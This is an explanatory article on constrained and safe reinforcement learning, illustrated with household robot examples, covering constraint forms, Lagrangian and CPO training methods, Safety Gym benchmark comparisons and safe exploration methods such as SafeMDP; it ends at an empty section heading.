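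Some constraints limit only the average cost at each step, so the risk can add up over a task. If a spill has a cost of 1 and the average cost may not exceed 0.001 at any step, up to 6% of 60-step deliveries can still end in a spill.

The strictest versions hold with probability one, or "almost surely". A designer can apply them to each step or to the total:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

Under the second version, a robot with a limit of three knocks per day may cause them at any time but must never cause a fourth that day. Policy A satisfies this kind of limit for any d of at least 1, and policy B only if d is at least 100.

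A guarantee with "probability one" applies to the mathematical model of the home. If the model assumes that the wheels never slip by more than two centimetres, the guarantee does not cover larger slips.

### Turning one form into another

Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms and show how to convert between several of them. Their main tool is a running record of the budget that remains. The robot that may knock the furniture three times starts with 3 and subtracts 1 after each knock. Keeping the total within 3 is then the same as never incurring a cost greater than what remains. With discounted costs, the rule for updating the remaining budget η is

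η_(t+1) = (η_t − c_t) / γ

starting from η = d. The proof requires that costs are never negative, so that the robot can't earn its budget back.

A limit on a total can be rewritten as a limit at every step if the robot's state includes the remaining budget, because the robot should drive differently with one allowed knock left than with three. The conversion works well for limits that must hold with probability one. Wachi and colleagues also apply it to limits on averages, but the limit at each step then depends on how much of the budget the policy uses on average, which a designer does not know before training.

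Another conversion replaces a chance constraint with a limit on an average, which is easier to handle. The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step can't be greater than the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. A designer who wants that probability to be at most 1% can therefore limit the expected number to 0.01. However, an agent can meet the 1% requirement and still exceed this limit. If a robot gets stuck on a wet patch in 0.5% of episodes and stays there for 20 steps each time, it meets the requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that a suitable cost limit implies the chance constraint but isn't equivalent to it.

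Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step in an episode and 0 to every other step. Without discounting, the average cost per episode then equals the probability of failure.

### Requirements about order and history

Some household rules concern the order of events, such as "do not reuse the cloth until it has been cleaned". Wiping a counter is harmless in itself, and a cloth that has just wiped up raw chicken juice may look clean, so a cost that depends only on the current state and action can't express this rule unless the state records what has happened to the cloth.

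*Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. It adds words about time, including "always", "next" and "until", to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. The rule about the cloth becomes

always (wipe → next (not wipe until wash))

After each wipe, the robot may not wipe again until it has washed the cloth. In English, this rule could either require the robot to wash the cloth eventually or only forbid wiping before it does. The standard definition of "until" in temporal logic requires the wash, so a robot that abandons the dirty cloth in the sink breaks the rule. Under a weaker definition, the robot may leave the cloth there forever.

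To train a robot on the weaker version, the designer converts the formula into a small state machine with three states: clean, dirty and violated. A wipe changes clean to dirty, a wash changes dirty to clean, and a wipe while the cloth is dirty leads to violated. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a designer can often add such a machine's state to the agent's own state. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 to entering "violated", which turns the rule into an ordinary cost limit.

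The number of combinations doubles with each cloth that can be clean or dirty, so ten cloths have 1,024. The formula also depends on software that detects a wash, and somebody has to decide whether a cold rinse counts as one.

Temporal rules can also require the robot to do something, such as reach a goal. This rules out a robot that never moves, which would satisfy most of the limits above. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the lowest-cost policy whose probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is at least a chosen value.

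Wachi and colleagues describe another rule about history, which requires that the robot can always return to its safe starting state. Ray and colleagues consider this a flawed general definition of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as cracking an egg, along with bad ones.

### Why stricter forms are harder to learn

A stricter limit leaves fewer feasible policies, so the best one can't earn a higher return and often earns less. Wachi and colleagues report that constraints requiring safety with probability one usually lead to safer behavior but less reward than constraints based on averages.

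Stricter forms also concern rarer events, about which the robot has less evidence. If it bumps furniture on most trips, a few dozen trips give a fair estimate of the average number of bumps per trip. To be 95% confident that it breaks a vase in fewer than one trip in a thousand, someone would have to watch about 3,000 trips without a breakage, which takes 150 days at twenty trips a day. No number of successful trips can establish that the robot will avoid breakages with probability one. Establishing that requires a model of the home or a separate mechanism that blocks bad actions.

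Researchers disagree about whether a limit that applies at every step is harder to handle than a limit on a total. Kushwaha and colleagues call it significantly harder, because the robot must stay safe at every moment despite chance events. Wachi and colleagues call it easier, both in theory and in practice. They may be describing different tasks. Checking the limit at one step only requires comparing two numbers, but obeying it for a whole episode is harder, because an action that is within the limit now can make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a robot rolling quickly towards a doorway may satisfy its distance limit until a child steps out, and then be unable to stop in time.

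In practice, however, stricter limits don't always reduce performance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observe that several earlier methods scored better because they enforced tighter limits than the benchmark required, even though scores were based on averages. In some of their own tests, the agent with a limit on excess cost also did better than agents with a limit on average cost. The mathematical argument is about the best possible policy, which training may not find under either kind of limit.

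Available software also influences the choice of constraint. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues found that widely used open-source packages mostly supported two forms: a limit on the average total penalty for unsafe behavior, and a limit on that total that holds with probability one. A designer who needs another form may have to write the algorithm, but avoiding that work is a poor reason to choose a constraint that doesn't match the safety requirement.

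### Who sets the limit

Safety Gym supplies the costs but not the limit, d. Ray and colleagues leave d to the system's human designer. The learning algorithm cannot work out, for example, how many broken vases a family will tolerate.

The acceptable limit on the rate of harm depends on whether it is judged for one home or for a whole fleet. At twenty trips a day, one breakage per thousand trips is about seven a year, which a family might tolerate. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots in homes would be accepting 73,000 breakages a year. If the harm were a scald, regulators would probably reject that limit, even though each family would see the same low rate per trip.

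People can choose a limit better if they know how much it reduces performance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train a policy that takes the limit, or budget, as an input, so that someone can later change it without retraining and see how the return changes. In a harder version of their driving task, they gave the car separate budgets for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With all three budgets at zero, the return was about −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 brought it to 2.4, while raising only the budget for setting vases in motion brought it to 6.6. A designer could use these results to see which restriction reduces the return most, but would still have to judge whether the vases are worth protecting.

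This flexibility also makes it easier to relax a limit. A household that can raise the budget from an app may do so on a busy evening, so the manufacturer may want to fix the limits on burns and leave only the limits on knocks adjustable.

Sometimes nobody can state the limit d, or even the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both from people's preferences. The limit only has meaning in the units of the cost, so doubling both d and every cost leaves the same policies feasible.

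### When no policy satisfies every limit

Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy is feasible, meaning that it satisfies all the constraints. In a real home this may be false. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* treats checking this as a separate problem, called the feasibility problem. For a small environment with known probabilities, linear programming, a standard calculation, can determine whether such a policy exists. A robot that is still learning lacks these probabilities, so when training fails to meet a limit, the limit may be impossible to meet or the training may have been poor. With all three budgets at zero, the car in the last example still had an average total cost of 4.3 per episode, and it is unclear from this result whether a better policy could have reached zero.

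A constraint may be satisfiable but leave no margin for error. Average excess cost is never negative, so a policy can meet the requirement E[(C − b)⁺] ≤ 0 only if that average is exactly zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that this makes optimisation harder, and they allow a small tolerance above zero during training.

A badly worded constraint can be impossible to satisfy, even in an ordinary room. If a robot must stay half a metre away from people at every step, a child who runs up to it will cause a violation whatever the robot does. A robot can control its own speed, so it can satisfy "move slowly when anyone is within half a metre", provided it has time to brake.

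Limits that are reasonable alone can also conflict. A family might tell its robot never to leave a hot pan unattended, and to leave the kitchen whenever a toddler comes in. If a toddler walks in while the hot pan is on the stove, the robot can't obey both rules. The CMDP requires both limits to be met and contains no ranking between them. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that satisfies the constraints above every agent that does not, but this doesn't help to choose between two agents that each break one rule. The family or the designer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, or add a third instruction, such as turning off the stove and calling an adult.

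## Training a policy under a cost limit

A cost limit defines which policies are acceptable, but a learning algorithm still needs a way to find a good one among them. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide this because it only maximizes a single number. Researchers have mostly either turned the limit into a penalty whose size the algorithm adjusts during training, or restricted each update so that the new policy's predicted cost stays within the limit.

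### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* combines the return and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a nonnegative weight on cost. If λ stayed fixed, this would be equivalent to the fixed penalty discussed earlier, since λd is the same for every policy. The Lagrangian method instead changes λ as the robot learns.

We can see why this enforces the limit by supposing that an opponent picks the λ that minimizes L for each policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_c − d is positive, so the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, raising λ can't lower L, so the opponent picks 0 and L equals the return. The policy that has the highest L against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution to the constrained problem.

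A computer can't work through every λ for every policy, so the algorithm moves both a little at a time. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so the opponent lowers L by moving λ in the direction of J_c − d. One round of training then has three steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of trips, and the algorithm estimates J_c, the average cost per trip.
2. The algorithm improves the policy with λ held fixed, using r − λc as the reward at each step.
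3. It updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The designer chooses the step size η, which sets how fast λ changes. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the second step. Ray and colleagues used two standard ones, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), both of which keep each new policy close to the last. They called the combinations TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

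A large λ can make the cost term dominate the objective and cause very large policy updates. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so the weights on return and cost always add up to 1.

### Ten rounds with the cup-carrying robot

The robot has the same two routes as before. The short route is worth 10, and the robot breaks the vase on 2% of trips. The long route is worth 4, and the robot breaks the vase on 0.1% of trips. Suppose the household accepts one breakage per 200 trips (d = 0.005), and the designer sets η = 5,000 and starts λ at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the algorithm is given the exact breakage rates, finds the better route in every round, and uses the same number of trips per round.

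A round on the short route exceeds the limit by 0.015, which adds 75 to λ. A round on the long route is 0.004 below the limit, which subtracts 20.

| Round | λ | Short route, 10 − 0.02λ | Long route, 4 − 0.001λ | Choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.000 | short | +75 |
| 2 | 75 | 8.5 | 3.925 | short | +75 |
| 3 | 150 | 7.0 | 3.850 | short | +75 |
| 4 | 225 | 5.5 | 3.775 | short | +75 |
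| 5 | 300 | 4.0 | 3.700 | short | +75 |
| 6 | 375 | 2.5 | 3.625 | long | −20 |
| 7 | 355 | 2.9 | 3.645 | long | −20 |
| 8 | 335 | 3.3 | 3.665 | long | −20 |
| 9 | 315 | 3.7 | 3.685 | short | +75 |
| 10 | 390 | 2.2 | 3.610 | long | −20 |

The robot switches routes each time λ crosses about 316, where the two routes are worth the same, and nobody had to calculate that number. In the second household, where the long route was worth only 2, λ would have risen past 421 with the same settings.

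λ never settles. From round 6 onwards it repeats a cycle of 19 rounds, with the short route in 4 and the long route in 15. Over a full cycle the robot breaks the vase on (4 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.001)/19 = 0.005 of its trips, which meets the limit exactly.

This follows from the update rule for λ. Each update adds η times the latest excess over the limit, and the "max" can only make λ larger, so λ is always at least η times the total excess so far. In this run λ never rises above 390, so the total excess never rises above 390/5,000 = 0.078. Spread over a thousand rounds, that is less than 0.0001 per round. In general, if λ stays bounded, the average cost over a long training run can't remain above d.

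### A limit that holds on average

The average in that argument covers all the policies the robot used during training, but most designers want to install just one. Stopping after round 9 or round 10 would not give them the best policy for this household. The round 9 policy takes the short route and breaks the vase on one trip in fifty, which is four times the limit. The round 10 policy takes the long route, which is safe but worth only 4.

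The best policy takes the short route on 4 trips in 19, chosen at random. It is worth 100/19, or about 5.26, and breaks the vase on 0.5% of trips. The designers could get it from the training run by saving the policies from one full cycle and drawing one at random before each trip. They could also use a policy network that makes the random choice itself, as neural networks for reinforcement learning usually can.

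The highest L that any policy can reach depends on λ. In the example, it is 10 at λ = 0, 7 at λ = 200, and 5.6 at λ = 400. Its lowest value over all λ is 5.26, at the tie point of about 316. This equals the return of the best policy within the limit, so the method loses no return when λ is chosen well. This property is called a *zero duality gap*. If the robot had to commit to one route for every trip, the best return within the limit would be 4, and the gap would be 1.26.

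Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap in general, provided that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare. This supported a method that researchers had been using without full justification, because the optimisation problem isn't convex and such problems often have a gap. But the theorem concerns the best possible policy for each λ, and training a neural network may settle on a worse one. Even the right λ doesn't single out the mixture that meets the limit, just as a fixed penalty at the tie point doesn't.

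### Why λ reacts too late

In a real training run, the policy changes gradually, so its cost rises and falls in waves instead of jumping between two values. λ rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. By then the penalty is heavier than it needs to be, and the policy keeps becoming more cautious. λ then falls slowly, and once it is low enough, the policy's cost rises above the limit again.

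*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this delay as a well-known weakness of the method, which makes behaviour unsafe while λ is small and too conservative once λ has grown large. Changing η reduces one problem but worsens another. With η = 500, the cup-carrying robot's λ would eventually stay between about 314 and 323, but the robot would first take the short route for 43 rounds in a row instead of five.

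Starting with a high λ doesn't reliably help either. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) started λ at 1,000 in two simple simulated tasks. The agent stayed within its limit but could earn substantially less reward. They add that the protection may not last. In one of their other runs, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 iterations, but when it learned to run, its cost shot up faster than λ could increase.

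A common remedy is the *PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller*, the standard device in control engineering for holding, say, an oven at a set temperature. The ordinary update of λ is the integral part alone, since it adds up past excesses. In 2020 Adam Stooke and colleagues added the other two parts. The proportional part responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative part responds to a rising cost, so it can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit.

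In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that fewer episodes went far over the cost limit with PID control than with PPO-Lagrangian, for a similar return. Later tests by Belouadah and colleagues were less favourable to PID control. It earned a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian in all five of their locomotion tasks (only barely in one), although its cost was slightly over the limit in two. It earned a lower return in all four navigation tasks, including one where it scored 6.4 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 21.8. A controller has to be tuned to the system it controls, and settings that suit a running robot may not suit one that steers around obstacles.

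Belouadah and colleagues keep the ordinary update of λ and add an extra weight on cost whenever the policy is over the limit. The extra weight is proportional to the excess and inversely proportional to the square of the slope, meaning how sharply the cost responds to small changes in the network. The weight is therefore smaller where the cost responds sharply, to avoid overshooting. It vanishes once the policy is back within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A simulated humanoid took 2.3 training epochs on average to get back within its limit where the slope was shallow, and 6.2 where it was steep.

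λ can also get stuck. It falls only when the measured cost is below the limit, which can't happen under the zero limit on average excess that Moghimi and Ávila Pires use. Without their small tolerance, every early mistake would raise λ permanently. In one driving task with a budget of zero, a tolerance of 0.0001 gave a return of 28.4 with an average cost of 1.8, whereas no tolerance at all gave 13.3 with a cost of 0.8.

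### Restricting each update

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, not just the last one or the average. Before each update, CPO predicts the new policy's cost.

The difficulty is that the algorithm has data only from the current policy. Trips on the long route reveal little about what would happen on the short one. CPO therefore considers only new policies that resemble the current one, and this neighbourhood is called the *trust region*. From the current policy π_k it looks for the policy π that will

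maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

- A_r(s, a) is the *advantage* of action a in state s: how much more return it brings than the current policy gets from that state on average. A_c is the same for cost.
- E averages over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take in them.
- D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ on average (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and δ is the size of the trust region.

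The left side of the first constraint is the new policy's predicted cost, which is the current policy's known cost plus the expected effect of the changed actions. This prediction does not account for the new policy also visiting different states. For example, a robot that turns left more often will spend more time near whatever is on the left. The resulting error is small inside a small trust region.

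A policy network has thousands of parameters or more, so even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO replaces the return and the cost with straight-line approximations in the parameters θ. The constraint becomes

c + b·(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0

where c is the current excess over the limit, J_c(π_k) − d, and b is the gradient, which gives the change in cost for a small change in each parameter. The algorithm can solve this version quickly. It then tests the proposed update against its samples and shortens the step until the predicted cost is within the limit.

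Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, for example because an earlier update went wrong. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost.

Suppose the cup-carrying robot takes the short route with probability q, and each update can change q by at most 0.1. Its breakage rate is 0.001 + 0.019q, so q can be at most 0.21 under the limit. If training starts on the long route, q rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.21, and stays there. If q starts at 0.5, the first update can lower it only to 0.4, where the robot still breaks too many vases. Training therefore takes recovery steps to 0.4 and then 0.3, after which q can reach 0.21. Unlike the Lagrangian run, neither of these runs oscillates, and both end at the best mixture of the two routes.

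CPO also has a multiplier, but it calculates a new one at each update instead of adjusting the old one, so it has no lag. The smooth run depends on the breakage rate being a straight line in q, which makes the prediction always right in this example.

### What the guarantee is worth

When the prediction is wrong, Achiam and colleagues can still bound the damage. They prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

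d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

In each state, the new policy's actions raise or lower the expected future cost by some average amount, and ε is the largest of these amounts across all states.

The bound is loose. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, and the new actions never change the expected number of future breakages by more than 0.001, the second term is 1.4. The theorem then allows about 1.4 breakages per trip in a household that accepts 0.005. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.001, the designer would have to shrink δ to about five billionths, and each update would hardly change the policy. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that would satisfy the limit every time, but they set it aside because its steps might similarly be too small when γ is close to 1.

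The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, with true averages, but the software uses linear approximations and estimates the averages from a finite number of trips. The theorem needs at least one policy in the trust region that meets the predicted limit, so it doesn't cover a recovery step. It bounds the average discounted cost, so it has the weaknesses of any limit on an average.

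To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues trained a second model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added this probability to the cost. They tested the method on a simulated point-shaped robot, a four-legged one and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded the limit or stayed too far below it. The comparison was careful because both methods used the same kind of trust-region update. In most of the tasks, however, the reported cost included the predicted probability.

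### Safety Gym in 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Joshua Achiam himself, got the opposite result when they ran both kinds of method on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. The environments combine three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and the researchers trained each algorithm with three random seeds in each environment.

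Every score is divided by the score of PPO trained without a cost limit. "Violation" in the table is the average cost above the limit of 25, divided by the amount by which unconstrained PPO exceeded 25.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
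| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but left most of the excess cost in place. CPO ranks lower because it broke the limit, and Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the 2017 paper. They blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. They also left out the model that predicts danger, but CPO came close to meeting its limit without that model in 2017, so the omission probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

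The figure of 0.24 averages very different results. PPO-Lagrangian kept about 0.35 of the return with the point robot and 0.37 with the car, but none with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO taught Doggo to walk, but under the cost limit the robot never learned to walk usefully. Some return was therefore lost because the robots had to behave safely, and some because of a failure to learn, which a better algorithm might avoid.

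### The same tests four years later

Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended the benchmark as Safety-Gymnasium, which most later papers use. They added robots, tasks with several agents, and locomotion tasks in which the cost comes from moving too fast, and they published their own versions of 16 algorithms. They also reported returns relative to unconstrained PPO, so readers can compare their results with those of 2019.

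Nine of Ji and colleagues' tasks correspond to the nine easier environments of Safety Gym. On these, PPO-Lagrangian kept an average of 0.35 of the return in 2019 and about 0.30 in the 2023 results, while TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.51 and 0.52. The simulators are not identical, because Ji and colleagues adjusted the point and car robots to reduce shaking, but the figures do not show that these methods had come to sacrifice less return. PPO-Lagrangian did better in the six locomotion tasks, where it cut the cost by 98% and lost 45% of the return.

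PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in six of the 20 reported navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in 12 but kept more of the return, about 0.64 on average against 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian.

The share of return kept can also mislead, because dividing by a poor unconstrained score understates how much return the constraint gives up. In one box-pushing task, a constrained algorithm earned 5.3 times as much return as unconstrained PPO. A limit can't raise the best possible return, so unconstrained PPO must have learned that task badly.

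Differences between implementations may explain part of the dispute about CPO. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations on a task in which the car drives to a series of goals, and all three exceeded the cost limit. Their own achieved 0.78 of the unconstrained return with a cost 1.63 times the limit. OpenAI's achieved 0.94 of the return at 2.49 times the limit, and a third achieved 0.46 at 1.25 times.

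### Results from 2026

Newer methods meet their limits more reliably. Belouadah and colleagues compared their algorithm, CSPO, with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average cost was below 25 in every task, while PPO-Lagrangian's was below 25 in five. In the four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, its return was about 2,000, compared with about 2,900 for an older algorithm that also met the limit.

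The comparison included C-TRPO, a 2025 method derived from CPO that reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies. C-TRPO still exceeded the limit in three of the four navigation tasks, with average costs between 28 and 35. CPO itself slightly exceeded the limit in two of the four, with average costs of about 27, which is far better than its 2019 results would suggest.

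Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, make the policy safer gradually instead of forcing it to meet the limit at once. Their algorithm first computes improved action probabilities without a neural network, provably moving towards policies that meet the limit. It then trains the network to copy these probabilities. They say this makes early training more stable, before the policy has learned where the limits lie. They claim that even the simplest algorithm of this type matches or beats highly tuned competitors.

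Moghimi and Ávila Pires report the largest gains. Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), limits the excess over a budget. The table shows results for UCP and CSPO on two tasks in which a robot has to reach a series of goals.

| Robot and paper | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | New method: return | New method: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Belouadah and colleagues | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
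| Point, Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 16.0 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 12.0 |
| Car, Belouadah and colleagues | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| Car, Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 14.8 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 11.0 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the shared baseline in these comparisons, but with the car it scores 14.8 in one paper and 27.7 in the other, even though both teams used the same software library for it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested each finished policy on 1,000 episodes, while Belouadah and colleagues averaged the middle half of the results from the last 100 epochs of training. That difference alone seems unlikely to nearly double a score, so the training settings probably differed too. Readers therefore can't conclude that UCP is better than CSPO by comparing their scores across the two papers.

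Other papers' setups differ even more. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that some change the simulator's time step or turn off the random layouts, and they consider their own results not directly comparable with those. Their own comparison is not perfectly even, because on the locomotion tasks they tried four budgets and selected the one with the best return after training, while the competing methods did not have that option.

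In the car task, most of UCP's improvement over PPO-Lagrangian came from better reinforcement learning, not from a better way of enforcing the cost limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a stripped-down variant of UCP, a Lagrangian method with an ordinary limit on average cost. It keeps their stronger learning algorithm, which predicts the whole distribution of future returns and, in navigation tasks, looks ten steps ahead when it updates its predictions. The variant achieved a return of 36.7 at an average cost of 19.2. That return was higher than UCP's and well over twice PPO-Lagrangian's. UCP's stricter limit made it more reliable, with 9% of episodes exceeding the cost limit, compared with 29% for the variant.

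### How much return a limit costs now

In 2019, a method that roughly met the cost limit earned about three quarters less return than an unconstrained one. No equally direct figure exists for 2026, because the main comparisons in *CSPO* and in the paper on UCP include only constrained methods.

Combining results from two papers gives a rough estimate of the return lost to the cost limit. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.43 of unconstrained PPO's return in the car task and 0.47 in the point task. Multiplying these fractions by the ratio of UCP's return to PPO-Lagrangian's gives about 0.97 and 0.75, so UCP would reduce the loss to a few percent in the car task and a quarter in the point task. But the estimate rests on PPO-Lagrangian's scores, which vary by nearly a factor of two between papers. It also compares UCP with PPO, which is a weaker learner. Without a limit, UCP's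 learner would presumably earn more than PPO, so the true loss would be greater.

The UCP paper's results for different budgets are better evidence, because the algorithm, simulator and test are the same. With the car among a few obstacles, budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 gave returns of 26.2, 30.1, 32.2 and 33.3. Raising the budget from 15 to 25 added only 3%, so a limit in this range reduces the return only slightly. With many more obstacles, the same four budgets gave 3.5, 5.7, 9.8 and 12.5, and the last increase added 28%. A strict limit removes most of the car's possible return in this second case, which a cluttered living room probably resembles more.

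## Limiting harm while the agent is still learning

The training methods described so far lower a policy's cost only after measuring it, so a robot has to break some vases before the algorithm can correct its policy. *Safe exploration* means learning by trying new actions without causing unacceptable harm.

### Three thousand trips

Moving carefully and watching what happens doesn't solve the problem, because it takes a long time to show that a rare accident is rare. Suppose the robot breaks the vase with probability p on each trip, independently of its other trips. The probability of n trips in a row without a breakage is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, this falls to 5% when

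n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

This is why the earlier test for a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trips to reach 95% confidence. A robot whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would break three vases on average in that many trips. Testing for a limit of one scald per million deliveries would take three million deliveries, or about 410 years for one robot making twenty a day.

The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same, but learning changes it after every batch of trips. A clean record under the old policy doesn't prove anything about the new one unless we know how the two are related. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls safe exploration generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, since nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. The methods below differ mainly in where they get that knowledge.

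Limiting harm during training also requires a way to measure it. Ray and colleagues proposed the average cost per step. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that this average treats many brief violations like one long one. They compare two simulated paths with similar total costs. One spends up to eight steps in a row inside a forbidden zone, and the other never more than three. They consider the long stay more harmful and less useful, because an agent learns where the boundary is by crossing it briefly. Their measure is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode. This makes sense for a cleaning robot that must keep off a carpet, but it would miss the severity of a burn, because a burn takes only one step.

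### Growing a safe region outwards

If a robot's wheels grip well at one spot on the floor, they will probably grip well ten centimetres away. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, build an algorithm called SafeMDP on this kind of assumption. The designer has to supply a few states that are known to be safe, a model of where each action leads, and a threshold h that some safety measurement must never fall below. The designer also supplies a constant L, which limits how fast the measurement can change with distance. SafeMDP then treats a new state s as safe if there is a known state s′ for which

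l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two states, and l(s′) is the lowest plausible value of the measurement at s′. This value comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity from noisy measurements and gives a margin of error for each prediction.

Suppose the robot measures grip on a scale from 0 to 1 and needs at least 0.3 to carry tea safely, and grip changes by at most 0.2 per metre. Grip at the charging dock is at least 0.8, so the floor within 2.5 metres of the dock is safe. The robot drives two metres down the hall and measures a grip of at least 0.7. The floor within two metres of that point is therefore also safe, which extends the known safe area down the hall to four metres from the dock.

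The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It uses the inequality to mark every state that it can count as safe.
2. It keeps those that the robot can reach from the region it already knows, and from which it can return through safe states.
3. Among these, it looks for states where a good measurement would enlarge the safe region, and picks the one it is most uncertain about.
4. The robot goes there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the model.

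Exploration stops when no remaining measurement could enlarge the safe region, or when the uncertainty is small enough. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually classifies everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They demonstrated the method with a simulated rover exploring an unknown map.

The proof depends on L being correct, and a puddle can make it wrong. Grip drops within a centimetre at the puddle's edge, much faster than 0.2 per metre, so the robot could roll onto wet floor that the inequality still classifies as safe. The designer could raise L to 20 per metre, but then the measurement at the dock would certify only the next 2.5 centimetres. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible if the safety measurement can jump without warning.

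The distance d can also be wrong. If d compares only positions, the two tables with the lamp and the pitcher are at distance zero, so the method would apply a good result from the safe table to the dangerous one. The method works much better for floors and slopes, where safety mostly varies gradually with position, than for objects that are tied together.

### Keeping a way back

SafeMDP requires a way back because a robot can reach a state that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had already defined safety by the ability to return in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They point out that the usual guarantees for exploration assume *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems violate this assumption because they would break before they had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore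 restrict exploration to policies that preserve the ability to return. In their experiments, which included exploring Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical methods. However, Turchetta and colleagues note that it has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step, which is computationally demanding even in small environments.

A rule against irreversible changes is attractive because the designer doesn't have to list the harms in advance. For example, the rule protects a vase even if the designer never thought of it, because the robot can't put a broken vase back together.

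But the objection that Ray and colleagues illustrate with the egg applies to much ordinary housework. A robot that had to keep every change reversible couldn't open a packet of biscuits or take out the rubbish. The rule also permits some harm, since a robot that pins a child against a wall for a minute and then backs away has returned to where it started. Whether a change counts as reversible also depends on what the state includes. If the state records only the robot's position, driving through the vase is reversible.

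These objections are strong against reversibility as a general definition of safety, but weaker against using it for a limited period of training. A robot learning to get around a house doesn't need to crack eggs. When it starts learning to cook, someone can exempt eggs and keep the rule for everything else. This still requires a list of permitted irreversible changes, but that may be easier to write than a list of every possible harm, and omitting a permitted change makes the robot too cautious rather than too reckless.

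### Learning from earlier accidents

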